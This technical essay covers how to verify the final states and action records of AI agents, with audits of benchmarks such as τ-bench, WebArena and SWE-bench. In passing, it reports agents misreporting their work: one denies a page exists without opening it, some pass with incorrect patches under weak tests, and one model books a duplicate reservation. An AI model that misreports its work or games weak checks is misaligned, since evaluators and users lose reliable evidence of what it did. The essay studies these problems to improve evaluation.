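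Replaying an agent's actions against a live service would send the email or charge the card again. *Beyond Static Endpoints* (2026) addresses this problem for programs that have to restart after an error. Its system repeats the reads but returns the stored result for each repeated write, so no write reaches the service twice. An evaluator needs the same precaution or a mock service.

The third remedy is to check the action record against a separate rule, such as "no reading the password file" or "no cancelling without Ana's consent". The verifier then passes a run only if the final state is acceptable and the record breaks no rule.

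### Right answers from forbidden evidence

Rules about what to record matter most for tasks whose only result is an answer. Flynt (2026), in *GroundEval*, calls an answer "state-invalid correct" if it is right but the agent reached it through evidence that the task didn't allow. In his example, an agent must decide whether Morgan, an employee, could have known by 5 March that the customer Acme was likely to leave. The agent answers yes after finding a report dated 12 March that names Acme. Even if yes is the right answer, the agent based it on a document that didn't exist on 5 March.

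GroundEval uses a contract for each task, which sets out the documents that count, the cut-off date, the access rights of the person concerned and the places the agent must search before it claims that something doesn't exist. A program compares the recorded tool calls with the contract. The total score is

(w₁ × answer score + w₂ × path score) × (1 − v)²

where v is the rate of access and date violations over all tool calls. For questions about what somebody could have known, w₁ is 0.4 and w₂ is 0.6. If a quarter of the calls are violations, the agent loses 44% of its score.

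Flynt's experiment does not show how common the problem is. He ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 96 questions about a simulated company and describes three runs in detail, all with wrong answers. In one, the agent denied that a page existed without having opened it. Two language models that graded the response without access to the correct answer gave it 0.90 and 0.85. This is good evidence against such judges, but comparing the response with the correct answer would also have caught the error. Flynt gives no count of correct answers that relied on forbidden evidence, so the case for that category rests on hypothetical examples like Morgan's.

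The published total for the second run seems to leave out the penalty for violations. The agent read meeting transcripts that were closed to the employee, and the program counted seven violations, but the reported total of 0.230 is 0.6 times the path score of 0.384.

### When a rule on the path is legitimate

Anthropic's engineers found that rules that fix the exact order of tool calls are brittle. In a hotel example from Microsoft, an agent would fail such a rule for skipping a customer profile it doesn't need or repeating a lookup after a network error. Microsoft's engineers therefore check the final records in most cases and use tool calls as evidence when a task requires or prohibits a particular action.

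A rule about the steps an agent takes is legitimate if someone with a stake in the task could object to a step itself, even when the final state is right. Ana could object to an agent that reads her passwords or cancels her booking without asking, but nobody has a reason to object to an agent that looks up the fare before looking up the passenger.

Such a rule should name the event that matters and leave the other steps unspecified. For example, a rule can require that Ana confirmed before the agent paid, because consent given afterwards is not consent to the payment. Flynt has the same aim, and his contracts limit the evidence without prescribing a sequence of steps.

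Required searches are harder to specify correctly. It is reasonable to expect an agent to look where a page would be before claiming that the page doesn't exist. In Flynt's example, the contract listed eleven documents, one of which settled the question. An agent that opened that document first could stop there, but it would lose points under a score that rewards coverage of the whole list. Similarly, an agent with a complete index could justify a negative answer without opening every folder. The rule should accept any sufficient search, so the evaluator has to work out in advance which searches would be sufficient.

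The contract can also be wrong about the world. In the run with the meeting transcripts, Flynt's contract assumes an employee can't know about a discussion if her role has no access to its transcript. But employees also learn about discussions by attending meetings or talking to colleagues. A deterministic program will apply a doubtful rule the same way every time, so somebody should review the rule as carefully as the reference state.

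The log also has gaps. Flynt notes that when a developer pastes evidence into the agent's instructions beforehand, that evidence never appears as a tool call. An agent that answers correctly from it may look as if it skipped the required search. Before failing a run because something is missing from the log, the evaluator has to know that the log would have included it.

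## Removing differences of order, format, time and generated identifiers

Even complete snapshots of two correct runs rarely match, because they differ in incidental details such as booking numbers and file order. Canonicalisation rewrites every state in one standard form, called the canonical form, so that a plain equality test can compare the results.

Let c(s) be the canonical form of state s. Herman and Hogan (2023), in *RDF Dataset Canonicalization and Hash Working Group*, an explainer for a web data standard, define canonicalisation by two properties, which carry over to states in general:

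- s ~ c(s), so every state is equivalent to its canonical form
- c(s) = c(t) if and only if s ~ t.

A canonicaliser that lacks the second property either treats states that differ in substance as the same, which risks false acceptances, or treats equivalent states as different, which risks false rejections.

The two properties also imply that applying c twice gives the same result as applying it once. Since c(s) is equivalent to s, both have the same canonical form, so c(c(s)) = c(s). Evaluators can easily test a rule for this by running it on its own output. Suppose a rule makes a single pass through a file and replaces every pair of newlines with one newline. It fails the test because the first run turns four newlines into two and the second turns two into one. The rule also treats a file with four newlines and a file with two as different, although its author wanted to ignore blank lines.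 Passing the test is only weak evidence that a rule is correct, because a function that turns every state into an empty file also passes.

For Ana's task, a canonicaliser could go through these steps:

1. Parse each file or database export into fields and values.
2. Convert all text to one character encoding and one style of whitespace.
3. Sort collections whose order has no meaning, such as the files in a folder.
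4. Replace clock values, such as the time at which the airline's software created the booking.
5. Rename the identifiers that the environment generated during the run.
6. Serialise the result, which means writing it out as one sequence of bytes.
7. Compute a hash of those bytes.

Every step can hide a real difference if the evaluator applies it to the wrong data.

### Parsing, whitespace and order

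*JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, published by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman as RFC 8785 in 2020, sets rules for writing JSON, a common text format for structured data, in one standard way. It gives the example of a parser that may read "055" as 55 if it treats the field as a number. Dropping the zero is harmless in a quantity, but it would make Ana's frequent-flyer number wrong. Long numeric identifiers can also change, because the scheme represents numbers as 64-bit floating-point values, which can't distinguish 9007199254740993 from 9007199254740992. Two records with those identifiers would end up with the same one. Rundgren and colleagues therefore tell developers to store such numbers as strings and to leave strings unchanged.

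Whitespace matters in some file types. In Python, indentation determines which lines belong to an "if". Suppose the agent writes Ana a script that checks her flight and, if it is delayed, logs the delay and emails her. If the line that sends the email loses its indentation, she gets an email after every check. In a Makefile, which lists the commands for building a program, each command line normally has to start with a tab, and the build stops with an error if it starts with spaces. A canonicaliser that collapses all whitespace gives the working and broken versions of either file the same form.

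The whitespace rule should therefore depend on the file type. A checker can ignore trailing newlines in trip.txt, but for Python code, comparing the parsed programs is safer. Rundgren and colleagues remove only the whitespace between the elements of a JSON file, where it never matters. They also leave text unchanged when Unicode, the standard for encoding characters, can encode the same accented letter in two ways. Ana couldn't see the difference between two such spellings of "José", but a program searching for one might miss the other.

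Sorting causes errors when order matters. Suppose Ana's first mail rule moves messages from the airline to a travel folder and stops, and her second deletes any message containing the word "offer". A message from the airline that begins "We can offer you a new departure time" goes to the travel folder. If the rules were in the opposite order, the mail program would delete it, but an evaluator who sorts the rules before comparing them would see no difference. A JSON file doesn't show whether the order of a list matters, so Rundgren and colleagues sort only the named fields of an object and forbid reordering lists.

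A sorted collection must also keep its duplicates. If the canonicaliser turns the charges on Ana's card into a set, two charges of €40 become one once their identifiers and times are removed. The sorting rule must be the same on every computer. *Archive metadata*, a guide from the Reproducible Builds initiative, which aims to make software compile to identical files every time, advises developers to sort file names independently of the computer's language settings.

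### Clock values

According to Reproducible Builds' *Timestamps*, the current time is the biggest source of differences when developers compile the same program twice. Under a specification from Reproducible Builds (2015), build tools write a reference time instead of the current time, usually the time of the last change to the source code. They can also use "clamping", which replaces every timestamp later than the reference time with the reference time and keeps the older ones, since those describe the source code.

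If an evaluator copied the method with the start of the run as the reference moment, it would hide some errors, because agents also write future times. Ana's flight leaves on 12 May, well after the run, so clamping would give 12 May and 13 May the same value and hide a booking for the wrong day. It could also hide a wrong meeting time in a calendar entry. Replacing only the times that fall within the run protects most future dates, but it still fails if the run takes ten minutes and the agent sets a reminder for five minutes ahead. It is safer to decide field by field, replacing a booking's creation time, which comes from the clock, and keeping its departure time.

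Even a real clock time may matter, because it can show the order of events. If Ana wanted a message before the agent paid, replacing both times with the same placeholder hides which came first. The canonicaliser can instead replace them with "first" and "second". It should do this only for events whose order matters, since otherwise harmless reorderings would count as differences.

A canonicaliser can convert a flight's departure time to UTC, the international reference time, without losing anything that matters here. In May, for example, 09:00 in Oslo becomes 07:00 UTC. But converting a weekly meeting to UTC can hide a difference between outcomes. If Ana's calendar has the meeting at 09:00 Oslo time, it stays at nine all year, but if the agent entered it as 07:00 UTC, it moves to eight in Oslo when Norway leaves summer time.

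### Generated identifiers

The simplest way to remove generated identifiers is to mask them, for example by replacing each one with an asterisk. This works for an identifier that nothing refers to. But most identifiers exist so that one record can refer to another, and masking removes those references.

Suppose Ana travels with a colleague, Ben. The agent has to create a folder for each of them and save each boarding pass in its owner's folder. The storage service gives every new folder and file an identifier, and each file's record contains the identifier of its folder.

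| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folder "Ana" | D41 | D88 | D63 |
| Folder "Ben" | D42 | D87 | D64 |
| ana.pdf | F10, in D41 | F55, in D88 | F29, in D63 |
| ben.pdf | F11, in D42 | F56, in D87 | F30, in D63 |

Runs 1 and 2 are correct. In run 3, the agent put Ben's boarding pass in Ana's folder, leaving Ben's folder empty. After masking, all three final states contain a folder called Ana, a folder called Ben, and two files that are each in folder *, so run 3 passes.

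Renaming avoids this. Let N(s) be the set of identifiers in s that did not exist in the initial state s₀. Two final states s and t are equal up to renaming if some one-to-one mapping π from N(s) onto N(t) turns s into t when applied to every new identifier in s, with existing identifiers left unchanged. This is an equivalence relation because the identity mapping is valid, and so are the inverse of a valid mapping and the composition of two valid mappings.

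For runs 1 and 2, the mapping is D41 → D88, D42 → D87, F10 → F55 and F11 → F56. For runs 1 and 3, matching the folder names requires D41 → D63 and D42 → D64. But ben.pdf is in D42 in run 1 and in D63, not D64, in run 3, so no mapping works for these two runs.

Existing identifiers must stay fixed because they refer to particular things. Ana may have two payment cards on file, both labelled "Visa". If the mapping could swap their identifiers, a charge on her employer's card would match a charge on her own. Some new identifiers must stay fixed too. If her employer asks for an expense claim numbered 2026-014, a claim with any other number is wrong, and renaming would hide the mistake.

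Keeping existing identifiers fixed also distinguishes a file that the agent edited from one that it deleted and recreated, since the recreated file has a new identifier. This is often useful because links and access rights may depend on the old identifier. An evaluator who doesn't care about links or access rights has to add an exception.

Identifiers can also appear in ordinary text, as the booking number does in trip.txt. The canonicaliser should give the number the same new name there as in the airline's table. If the file contains somebody else's booking number, that number won't get the same new name as Ana's, so the states won't match and no separate check is needed. A simple search-and-replace is risky when identifiers are short. If the new booking's number is 12, the canonicaliser would also change "12 May".

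### Graph isomorphism

Trying every mapping soon becomes impractical, since there are 3,628,800 mappings for ten new objects and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for twenty. Finding a mapping that makes two states match is, in general, the graph isomorphism problem. If each object is a node and each reference an arrow, two states are equal up to renaming exactly when relabelling the new nodes turns one graph into the other. Longley (2024) notes in *RDF Dataset Canonicalization* that the worst cases are believed to be hard to solve quickly, but that they rarely, if ever, occur in real data.

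Longley's document is a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for RDF, a format that expresses data as a graph of short statements such as "this file is in this folder". Some nodes have a web address as a permanent name, while others, called blank nodes, have only temporary labels. Hogan's *Canonical Forms for Isomorphic and Equivalent RDF* explains that relabelling blank nodes one-to-one changes neither the structure nor the meaning of the graph. In an agent task, the permanent names correspond to identifiers that existed before the run, and the temporary labels correspond to identifiers generated during it.

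Longley's algorithm gives each blank node a new name based on its connections. It collects all statements that mention the node, writes "a" for the node itself and "z" for any other blank node, then sorts the statements and hashes them. Nodes with a unique hash get the names c14n0, c14n1 and so on, in the order of their hashes. If several nodes share a hash, the algorithm follows their links to other blank nodes, then the links of those nodes, and computes a second hash from the paths. If nodes still tie, it can name them in any order.

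For the boarding passes, the first round of hashes is enough. In runs 1 and 2, Ben's folder appears in two records, its own and that of ben.pdf. In run 3, it appears only in its own, so the hash is different. The documentation for an RDF library on Hex, a package registry, has an even smaller example. In one graph, a node points to a second node, which has the value 42. In the other, a third node has that value instead. The graphs look the same with all labels masked, but the library correctly reports that they are not isomorphic.

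Matching is usually easy because agents mostly work with typed records, such as database rows whose columns have fixed meanings. A folder can match only another folder, and names, dates and email addresses identify most objects without a search. Even if both folders were called "Untitled", the records of the files in them would distinguish the folders. In RDF, a file's name and its location are separate statements, so the two folders would tie in the first round and the algorithm would need a second round to separate them. Two empty folders called "Untitled" would tie under any method, and they are interchangeable.

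Ties take a lot of computation to resolve when many objects have the same content and refer to one another, as dozens of untitled, interlinked tasks in a project tool might. Mirabolic (2020), a consultancy that reviewed an earlier version of the algorithm, found its implementation extremely slow in certain simple cases. Longley requires programs to stop with an error if a dataset seems likely to take too long to process. An evaluator needs a similar limit and should count a run as undecided if its comparison is stopped this way, because there is no evidence for a pass or a fail.

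Simpler renaming methods tend to mishandle differences in order. A canonicaliser that names new folders in order of creation would reject run 2, in which the agent created Ben's folder first. So would one that sorts the records by their generated identifiers and then numbers them in that order. The canonicaliser must ignore generated identifiers when sorting, and sort again after renaming.

### Serialising and hashing

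Rundgren and colleagues specify the exact bytes of a JSON document: sorted field names, no whitespace between elements, one notation for each number (4.50 becomes 4.5) and UTF-8 encoding. Their scheme doesn't rename anything, so two correct bookings with different booking numbers remain different. Herman and Hogan warn that comparing this scheme with the canonicalisation of RDF can mislead, because the JSON scheme only changes how a document is written. Longley's algorithm for RDF renames blank nodes but doesn't change values, so the integers "01" and "1" remain different. An evaluator will probably need rules for both rewriting values in a standard format and renaming identifiers.

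Serialising can also give different states the same text. If a program joins file names and contents without separators, a file "a" that contains "bc" and a file "ab" that contains "c" both become "abc". JSON's quotation marks and brackets prevent this.

The hash makes the result short enough to store and compare. With a full 256-bit SHA-256 hash, an accidental match between different states is so unlikely that evaluators can ignore it, but some may shorten the hash to save space. With only 32 bits, about 77,000 different states are enough for an even chance that two of them share a hash.

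When two hashes differ, the evaluator still has to find out why. As Longley points out, comparing the canonical forms line by line can exaggerate the difference, because the new names depend on the content and one change can alter several of them.

### Identical builds and diffoscope

Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies of all specified artifacts. The software's authors or distributors decide which files count as artifacts, and they usually leave out build logs, so even a test for exact equality depends on a decision about what to compare. According to notes from a meeting on the definition, Reproducible Builds participants also agreed on "no specialized comparator". They wanted developers to remove differences during the build so that anyone could check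 the result with an ordinary hash.

Evaluators can prevent some of these differences in a mock service by stopping the clock or fixing the source of random numbers, but identifiers can still differ between runs. If the service always gives the first new folder the number D41, that number can go to Ana's folder in one run and Ben's in another, depending on which folder the agent creates first.

For folders, the initiative's guide recommends an archive with sorted file names, a standard modification time, and owner and group numbers set to zero. It also describes how to give every file standard permissions. Standardizing permissions makes sense for software packages, but in Ana's folder it would hide that the agent had let every user of the computer read trip.txt.

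Often nobody can change the original build, so the remaining option is to canonicalise its output. Sharma, Baudry and Monperrus (2025), in *Canonicalization for Unreproducible Builds in Java*, tested this on 12,283 rebuilt files that differed from the published versions. Google's tool OSS-Rebuild made 1,165 of them (9.5%) match. The researchers then studied the causes of the differences and added their own rules, which raised the number to 3,303 (26.9%).

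A higher rate doesn't prove that a canonicaliser is better, because one that emptied every file would reach 100%. Sharma and colleagues warn that a careless canonicaliser can remove meaningful differences and report a failed rebuild as a success. They describe the 2024 backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression library used in almost all Linux distributions. The backdoor was in the official release archives but not in the public source repository, so a rule that ignored anything found only in the release archive would have hidden it. *Levels of Binary Equivalence for the Comparison of Binaries from Alternative Builds* (2024) studies looser forms of equivalence between compiled programs and addresses this concern by testing how often they are correct on a separate benchmark.

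The initiative's comparison tool, diffoscope, helps explain why two outputs differ. It unpacks archives, including nested ones, and converts many binary formats into readable text before comparing them. Its website lists SQLite databases among the supported formats, so an evaluator could use it on some database snapshots as well as on folders. According to the Arch Linux manual page *diffoscope*, the tool returns 0 if the inputs are the same, 1 if they differ and 2 if something went wrong. A verifier shouldn't fail a run because diffoscope returned 2, since the comparison didn't finish.

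The tool also supports masks, which let a user exclude files by name, ignore permissions and timestamps, or replace all text that matches a pattern. Patterns easily match too much. Ana's booking number, AB123, has two letters and three digits, as do many flight numbers, so a pattern for that format would also hide a wrong flight number in trip.txt.

### Masks and learned masks

Masks that name individual fields are easier to control. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026), for example, explicitly ignores fields such as the time of a record's last update. An evaluator could instead list only the fields that count. If a software update adds a field, a mask leaves it in the comparison, so correct runs may fail, while a list of relevant fields leaves it out, so errors in it pass. The mask is probably safer, because people notice a sudden series of failures. Participants in Reproducible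 Builds' *Collaborative Working Sessions* discussed a similar choice, whether to list what a build depends on or what it doesn't, but did not settle it.

Evaluators can also learn a mask by running the same correct solution several times and ignoring whatever varies. Twitter's *Diffy* (2015) describes a related testing tool that sends each request to three copies of a web service, one running new code and two running the same old code that is known to work. Any difference between the responses of the two old copies must be noise.

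Comparing the old copies on a single request can miss random noise. Suppose each response contains a random true-or-false value. The old copies agree half the time, and in half of those cases the new copy has a different value, so a quarter of all requests raise a false alarm. Diffy therefore measures, over many requests, how often the old copies disagree with each other and how often the new copy disagrees with one of the old ones. If the two rates are roughly equal, it ignores the disagreements. According to Microsoft's *Shadow Testing*, Diffy's original author now maintains a version called Opendiffy.

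To apply the idea to agents, an evaluator should replay one fixed list of correct actions from the same initial state. A mask learned from several successful agent runs would wrongly cover both the flight and the email text, because some agents would book F1 and others F2, and each would word its emails differently.

The number of replays matters as well. A random true-or-false value has a 50% chance of staying the same across two replays, but only a 0.2% chance across ten. Rare differences are harder to find. If a tool leaves a log file in one run out of a hundred, there is a 37% chance that a hundred replays contain no log file. Slow changes are even harder to find. If all the replays take place on the same day, the date never varies, and correct runs will start to fail the next day. The evaluator can prevent this by setting the clock to different days across the replays.

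A learned mask is most dangerous when a field is both unstable and important. Suppose fares in the mock reservation system vary between €210 and €290. The mask covers the fare because it differs between replays, so an agent that pays €400 passes despite Ana's limit of €300. Diffy's comparison of rates wouldn't solve this, because it measures how often values differ, not whether they are acceptable. Fares would almost always differ between two correct runs, and also between a correct run and one that overpaid, so the rates would match even if an agent overpaid every time. Diffy's method also needs many requests, whereas a verifier has to judge each run on its own.

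It is therefore better to use the replays only to find the fields that vary, and to let a person decide how to handle each one. Some fields can be ignored, and generated identifiers need renaming. For many of the others, a condition can replace the test for equality. For example, the fare can be any amount up to €300, and the booking's creation time can be any time during the run.

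## Accepting more than one valid solution

The bookings on F1 and F2 are both acceptable, but no canonicaliser should make them match, so Ana's acceptable set contains at least two equivalence classes. Evaluators can handle such a task in four ways, and many benchmarks mix them.

| Method | What the author writes for Ana's task | Good states it may reject | Bad states it may accept |
|---|---|---|---|
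| One reference state | A request that only F1 satisfies, and the final state with F1 booked | Solutions that the wording failed to rule out | Few, if the comparison covers the whole environment |
| List of reference states | One final state with F1 booked and one with F2 | Solutions missing from the list | Few, on the same condition |
| Predicates over the state | "A confirmed refundable booking for Ana at no more than €300", and so on | Solutions that break a condition nobody needed | Errors that no condition covers |
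| Behavioural tests | A program that tries to check in with Ana's passport | Solutions that lack a detail the test happens to use | Errors that no test triggers |

### One reference state and a precise request

τ-bench is the main example of the first method. For each task, the author writes down a correct sequence of tool calls. When a run ends, τ-bench's published code hashes the agent's database, reloads the initial database, carries out the author's calls on it and hashes the result. If the hashes differ, the run fails. In some tasks the agent must also tell the customer certain facts, such as a total price, and the code searches the agent's messages for them.

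τ-bench's code hashes the whole database, including every customer's records, so a run fails if the agent corrects Ana's order and also edits Ben's. Pysklo and colleagues write that τ-bench "checks only the target state" and not whether the agent accidentally changed something unrelated, but this doesn't fit the code. The state diff in their own benchmark, Agent-Diff, has a different advantage over a hash because it lists the rows that changed.

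When a verifier compares whole databases, every write can affect the result. The 2025 paper *Small Actions, Big Errors* (SABER) studied how runs on τ-bench deviate from the correct number of state-changing actions. Each additional deviation cut the odds of success by 55% to 92% on the airline tasks and by 87% to 96% on the retail tasks. Much of this effect probably comes from the verifier, since an extra write usually changes the database hash and an extra lookup never does. The order of writes can also matter if a mock airline numbers new bookings in the order they are created.

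Designers still choose this method for new benchmarks. In *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), the agent writes a small interface, a simulated user enters information through it, and the run passes only if the final database exactly matches the reference. The full version has 1,000 tasks, and someone has to make sure each has only one right outcome.

This is hard to do even for 50 tasks. According to the page *τ-bench (airline, original)* on Princeton University's agent leaderboard, 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems in their grading or specification. A companion page, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, covers the remaining 26 and lists what was wrong with the other 24. Some reference solutions contain the wrong passenger details or cancel flights that the airline's policy doesn't allow the agent to cancel. Other tasks are ambiguous or require changes to flights on dates that have already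 passed.

Sierra, where Yao and colleagues developed τ-bench, has since released τ³-bench with corrections to the airline, retail and telecom tasks. Many of the corrections came from an audit by Amazon, and some from Anthropic. When a reference solution contradicts the written policy, the usual correction is to change the solution. To study how agents learn unwritten rules, *PolicyBank* (2026) instead treats the recorded solution as what the company really wants and the written policy as flawed. An auditor can't determine which of the two is right from the contradiction alone.

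### When the policy allows two readings

An audit can correct a wrong answer, but on some tasks the reference solution is only one of several defensible ones. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, went through the policies of τ²-bench clause by clause and found 17 places where an agent could justify more than one action. Cao then examined 12 runs per task, four each by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3. Five of the gaps affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. These six tasks illustrate the problem:

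| Task | What the policy leaves open | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Can a customer get compensation for a delay without changing or cancelling the reservation? | 1 of 12 |
| 27 | The same question | 0 of 12 |
| 13 | If the agent may not change a booking, may it cancel the booking and make a new one? | 9 of 12 |
| 29 | The same question | 5 of 12 |
| 32 | May the agent upgrade a basic economy ticket and then change the flights, which basic economy doesn't allow? | 1 of 12 |
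| 45 | The same question | 6 of 12 |

In Task 2, a customer complains about a delayed flight. The agent may offer a certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". Most agents thought they had to change or cancel something first, so they offered nothing. The reference solution includes a $50 certificate. An airline could reasonably intend either reading, but an agent that reads the clause strictly fails the task every time.

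The three models together passed 37% of their runs on the seven affected tasks and 51% on the rest. The gap was 32 percentage points for GPT-5 and about five for each of the other two. Cao argues that the affected tasks are not simply harder, because difficulty should hurt the strongest model least. That is plausible, but the size of the gap is doubtful. A task could be confirmed as affected only if at least one run had failed, so tasks that all three models always passed could only be in the comparison group. Each model also had only 28 runs on the affected tasks.

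Some of the failures may also be real. In three of its four runs on Task 29, GPT-5 refused to change the customer's flights and booked a second reservation alongside the first. Refusing the change may be defensible, but a customer who asked to replace a trip probably doesn't want both reservations.

The benchmark's retail policy also has gaps, but Cao found no affected tasks among the 114 retail tasks. For example, the policy doesn't say whether a customer can cancel an order after modifying it. The question never comes up in a run because modifying an order changes its status, and the software then rejects every further write. The retail tools contain 32 such checks. The airline tools have 18 checks and leave some decisions, such as who qualifies for compensation, entirely to the agent.

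### A list of reference states

If two outcomes are acceptable, the author can record both. Cao recommends accepting several outcomes when a policy is truly underspecified. For Task 2, adding a second reference state without the certificate would be enough. For Ana's task, the list of reference states would contain one with F1 and one with F2. The verifier canonicalises the final state as before and passes it if it matches any state on the list.

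Each entry describes a whole state, so a run can't pass by combining parts of different solutions. A run that books F2 but saves the itinerary for F1 fails because it matches neither reference state. It would pass if the check used two separate rules, one requiring the booking to be on F1 or F2 and the other requiring trip.txt to describe F1 or F2, even though Ana would turn up at the wrong time.

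However, lists grow quickly. If each of the two flights has three free seats and Ana has two cards, there are already 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 acceptable states. If the task also asks for a short email to the hotel, there is no practical limit, because the email can be worded in so many ways. A list can also go out of date. If a developer lowers the fare of a third flight in the mock airline to €280, booking it becomes correct, but the verifier will reject that booking until somebody adds it to the list.

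An author can generate the list with a program that searches the initial database for every flight that meets the conditions, then carries out the reference solution once for each. This keeps the list up to date, but the author still has to write the conditions precisely, so it may be simpler to check the final state against them directly.

If the list of accepted final states includes "nothing changed", the task author also has to check the agent's message. An unchanged state is correct for an agent that read the compensation clause strictly and explained its refusal, but an agent that never replied would also pass.

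### Predicates over the state

A predicate is a condition that is either true or false of a state. In Agent-Diff, the author writes predicates about the state diff. Each specifies the kind of change (insertion, deletion or update), the table, conditions on the fields, and how many such changes there should be. For Ana's task, one predicate could require exactly one new row in the bookings table, with Ana as the passenger, the right route and date, a refundable fare of at most €300 and the status "confirmed". This accepts F1, F2 and any matching flight that somebody adds later.

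The count prevents the common mistake of passing an agent that booked both flights just because a suitable booking exists. Agent-Diff's separate limit on all other changes covers fees, emails and stray edits.

Predicates suit tasks where the agent must choose something within limits. One calendar task in Agent-Diff requires an event on Saturday evening at a time when a colleague is free. A task author can accept every free slot with a condition on the start and end times, whereas a list would need an entry for each possible minute.

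Every condition can also introduce errors. WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on self-hosted copies of websites, is the best documented case because several groups have reviewed it. Many of its tasks end in a short answer, and the verifier checks whether that text meets a condition. According to *Surfer 2* (2025), which presents a web agent, 45 tasks require an exact match with the reference answer, while 176 only require that certain strings appear in the agent's answer.

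Exact matching is often too strict. *AgentOccam* (2024) notes that it rejects fuller versions of the right answer. Some tasks also contain typos in text that the agent has to reproduce, so an agent that corrects the spelling fails. *WebChoreArena* (2025) reviewed 229 tasks and found faulty annotations in 75 and evaluation problems in another 59. In a typical case, the verifier accepted only the bare answer, but the instruction didn't include that requirement.

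Searching a response for the correct string is often too loose a test. If the correct answer is "F1", a response that lists every option passes, and so does "It is not F1". Zhu and colleagues estimate that errors in WebArena's string matching inflate agents' scores by 5.2%. They recommend handling negation, guarding against agents that list every option, and choosing answers that are hard to guess.

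*WebArena* therefore makes both kinds of error, and the size of each is uncertain. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited failed runs from five benchmarks and classed 10.7% of the verdicts as false rejections (95% confidence interval 6.7% to 16.6%) and another 4.7% as failures on broken tasks. For WebArena, 21.7% of the verdicts were false rejections. One agent failed even though it had correctly listed the five posts among a forum's top ten that recommend a single book. The WebArena figure may rest on only about five runs, since 5 out of 23 is 21.7% and the audit's sample from another benchmark contained 23 verdicts.

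### The repairs in WebArena Verified

*WebArena Verified*, the most thorough attempt to repair the benchmark, audited all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and replaced substring matching with comparisons specific to each data type. These comparisons can treat "$1,200.00" and "1200" as the same price without accepting a sentence that merely contains "1200". For tasks that change a website, the revised verifier checks the state of the backend.

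Agents must now also answer in a fixed JSON format, which ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* documentation describes. The agent states what type of task it carried out, gives a status such as SUCCESS or NOT_FOUND_ERROR, and puts any requested data in a list. In the old format, "N/A" covered every kind of impossible task. Now an agent can report that it lacks permission to delete a post, and the verifier can distinguish this from a post that doesn't exist.

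The fixed format removes a source of false rejections without limiting the choices in the task itself, so Ana could still get F1 or F2. It makes the request slightly less realistic, since few people ask for answers in JSON, but ServiceNow's engineers point out that current models rarely struggle to produce it. An agent that gives the right answer in the wrong format will still fail, which may be fair if the instruction is clear.

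ServiceNow's *A verified version of the WebArena Benchmark* describes the released software's verifiers as working from the agent's answers and recorded network traffic. If a verifier infers a change from the browser's request, it relies on the server having carried out that request correctly. Reading the database afterwards would show whether it did, but requires access to the database.

### Behavioural tests

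Listing the accepted final states or setting conditions on the files rarely works for programming tasks, because two programmers can correctly fix the same bug in different files, with different function names. Evaluators therefore run the modified program and check what it does. In the terms used earlier, each test is a series of actions followed by a query, and every state that gives the required results passes.

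SWE-bench is the best-known benchmark of this kind. Its designers collected resolved bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives a report and the code from before the fix, and has to edit the code to resolve the report. The verifier runs hidden tests written by the project's developers. Some fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, and others check that the rest of the program still works. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and selected 500 for a cleaner version, SWE-bench Verified.

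Even this version has many faulty tests. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported on a second audit. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious problems in 59.4% of them:

| Problem | Share of the 138 tasks | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
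| The tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| The tests check functions that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other problems | 5.1% | 7 |

The audit's summary describes all 59.4% as tests that reject correct solutions. The detailed text is worded more cautiously and describes faults in the tests, the description or both. The first two rows, which clearly involve false rejections, add up to 54.3%. The 138 audited tasks were the hardest ones for a strong model, so the percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of all 500, and nobody audited the other 362 in this round.

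One task from the first row involves a program that draws diagrams of Python code. The requested change was to include type information in the diagrams, such as "a : String". The developers' fix added a helper function called get_annotation, and the hidden tests import it by name. An agent that produces perfect diagrams but gives its helper a different name fails before any test runs. Users of the diagrams could not tell the difference, so the specification should not have allowed the test as an observer.

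The function nthroot_mod, which finds roots in modular arithmetic, illustrates the second row. The developers fixed three faults in it at once, but the task description covers only one, a missing root at zero. Models often fixed that fault but failed the tests for the other two.

Faulty tests can also reward memory. In a task from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter named edit_only, which the description doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2 solved the task by recalling from Django's release notes that version 4.1 had added a parameter with this name. An equally good programmer who had never seen the release notes would have had to guess the name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's researchers had considered almost impossible.

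### SWE-bench Pro and the opposite error

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. Frontier models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Agents with access to the code investigated them, and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all tasks). In a parallel review with five engineers per task, the count was 249 (34.1%). The estimate lies between the two. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so more may be broken.

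A model can still pass a broken task. If 30% of the tasks are broken and the best model passes 80.3%, it must pass at least a third of the broken ones. It may have guessed the names that the tests require or memorized them in training. Some of the tests may also have been too easy, because the audit counts a task as broken if its tests would pass an incomplete fix. The agents put 4.1% of the benchmark in this group, while the engineers named it as the most common problem for 9.4%.

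Other researchers have measured the opposite error, accepting incorrect solutions, in the earlier benchmarks. Yu and colleagues, cited by Zhu and colleagues, found that agents passed with incorrect patches on 7.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection, and 5.2% in SWE-bench Verified. Correcting the scores changed 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard. In KernelBench, where agents write fast numerical code, Zhu and colleagues found that weak tests inflated the success rate by 31 percentage points.

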